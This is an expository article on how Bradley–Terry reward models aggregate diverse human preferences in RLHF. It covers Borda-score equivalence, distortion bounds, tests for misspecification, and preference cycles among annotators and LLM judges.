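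They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score if annotators compare all pairs equally often, data are unlimited and the model can represent any scores. This follows from the condition on win totals. They also add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order. The result can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the 0.7 cycle, for example, all three Borda scores are equal, but unequal sampling can make the fitted scores differ.

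A Borda score counts how many annotators prefer a response and takes little account of how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The students who need the grant lose a lot when it is left out, but they are a minority, so training on the pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less.

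Ranking by Borda score also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, A, C, then A has a Borda score of 0.775 and B has 0.725. If the minority instead reports B, C, A, then A's score falls to 0.55 and B wins. Nobody prefers C to A, but collecting more comparisons would not reveal this if the minority keeps misreporting.

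As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters for that response. In their 2023 experiments on HH-RLHF, this method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which comparisons came from which instruction. Penalising responses with a wide distribution also made the model much less likely to rank harmful answers to jailbreak prompts above harmless ones.

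### What pooling costs in average utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a learner can lose by pooling users' comparisons. Each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how consistent users are. At β = 5, a user with u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it learns, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity.

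In an example with two responses and β = 5, 31% of users give x a utility of 1 and y a utility of 0, while the other 69% give y a utility of 0.2 and x a utility of 0. The average utility of x is 0.31 and that of y is 0.14, but y wins 50.6% of the pooled comparisons. A method that chooses the majority's favourite therefore picks y and gets less than half of the achievable average utility. This distortion occurs because the link function is steepest near zero, so a mild preference changes the win probability by more, relative to its size, than a strong one does.

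Making the majority's preference even weaker, and adjusting the size of the groups to keep y just ahead, brings the ratio up to 2.53. In general, its limit is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 once β is more than a few units. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. With several comparisons per user, the same lower bound applies to a wide group of methods that includes the ones below:

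| Method | Without a limit on KL divergence | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, or DPO | between about β and order β² | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning (von Neumann winner) | about β/2 | about β/2 |

If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of the Bradley–Terry method under a KL limit can be arbitrarily large, even for fixed β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the pairs are sampled. Both results are worst cases over all possible groups of users, so they don't show how much distortion a typical Bradley–Terry reward model causes.

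Gölz and colleagues point out that the same issue affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with many different tasks. If every pair of models is compared equally often, the leaderboard effectively ranks them by Borda score. If some pairs are compared much more often than others, the ranking can also depend on those frequencies.

### How many comparisons reveal the failure

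A developer might reasonably want to know whether Bradley–Terry holds before relying on it. With three items the check is simple, because the model requires the log-odds around the triangle to cancel:

log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A) = 0.

In the 0.7 cycle the sum is 2.54. To detect a departure 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the large-sample formula gives these requirements:

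| True preferences | Comparisons needed, all three pairs |
|---|---|
| Cycle with probability 0.7 | about 50 |
| Cycle with probability 0.55 | about 800 |
| Cycle with probability 0.51 | about 20,000 |
| Thurstone's model, neighbours at 0.7 | about 100,000 |

A strong cycle is easy to detect if one knows which items to compare. When preferences follow a consistent ranking but their link function differs slightly from Bradley–Terry's, the difference is nearly impossible to detect, but ignoring it does correspondingly little harm.

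With many items, the tester may not know which pairs violate the model. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) treats this as a minimax problem, in which a test must detect even the least favourable departure of a given size from the model. Experimenters have long tested such models, and the paper cites work by Davidson and Marschak from 1959.

Suppose every pair among 100 items has a win probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, assigned at random. Every item wins about half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and the model predicts about 0.5 for every pair. If annotators judge each pair only once, the results look exactly like fair coin tosses, and no test can detect the failure. If two annotators independently judge each pair, they agree with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50. Over 4,950 pairs this produces about 99 extra agreements, compared with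 a standard deviation of about 35, which is fairly strong evidence from 9,900 judgements. Identifying which item in each pair is more likely to win, with 95% confidence per pair, would take about 65 judgements of each pair, or 320,000 in total.

So a developer needs far fewer comparisons to discover that the model is wrong than to replace it. Here, picking any three items and comparing them repeatedly would take even fewer, at most about 1,800 judgements. But this works only because the model fails everywhere. If it fails for a few pairs among thousands, the tester has to find them first, as in the hidden-pair problem for rankings.

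Repeated judgements of a pair have to come from different people, because one annotator who sees the pair twice may remember the first answer. The resulting agreement would not be evidence of the group's preferences.

Testing is much harder when people choose from sets larger than pairs. The multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to such choices, assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of this assumption with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples exponential in the number of options. The number of possible choice sets also grows exponentially, from 1,013 sets of two or more for ten options to about 10³⁰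 for 100. A test that uses only pairs avoids this growth, since 100 options form just 4,950 pairs, but it can't show whether the model also holds for larger sets.

### Counting cycles among real judges

The most direct evidence against a single score would be cycles in actual judgements. A raw count of cycles can mislead, however, because random variation produces them even when the true preferences are consistent. If each pair in a group of three gets one judgement, or the majority of 11 judgements, the chance of observing a cycle is:

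| True preferences | One judgement per pair | Majority of 11 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, neighbours at 0.7 | 15% | under 1% |
| All three items equal | 25% | 25% |
| Cycle with probability 0.7 | 37% | 78% |

Judges who follow Bradley–Terry perfectly could therefore produce data in which 20% of triplets are cyclic. Majority votes separate the first row from the last, but they don't help with items of equal quality, where either item is still equally likely to win the majority. A high rate of cycles among near-ties is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

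The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, single judgements are as likely to produce the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A as the reverse cycle, whatever the scores, because the odds around the triangle multiply to 1. In the 0.7 cycle, 93% of the observed cycles go the same way. An experimenter can therefore test Bradley–Terry without fitting any scores, by collecting several independent judgements of the same three responses and checking whether the cycles favour one direction.

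Disagreement between annotators isn't evidence of cycles either. Two annotators who follow the same Bradley–Terry model disagree 42% of the time about a pair with a win probability of 0.7. Low agreement means that comparisons are noisy, but the underlying preferences can still form a ranking without cycles.

Many preference datasets can't show cycles. If a prompt has only two responses, a cycle is impossible, and some pair of scores always reproduces the win probability. If an annotator ranks several responses at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, that annotator's pairs can't form a cycle. Cycles can then appear only when the developer combines rankings from different people. To measure inconsistency in individuals, an experimenter has to show the same person each pair from a set of three responses separately, several times, preferably mixed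 with other questions so that the person doesn't just remember a ranking.

Language models used as judges are easier to test, because they can judge the same pair thousands of times without remembering it. If a judge is set to give the same answer every time, any cycle in its answers is a real inconsistency and not random variation. The cycle may still not come from the content of the responses. For example, if the judge tends to favour whichever response it sees first, presenting A before B, B before C and C before A can produce a cycle among three equally good responses. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this effect when the advantage of going first is the same for all three pairs.
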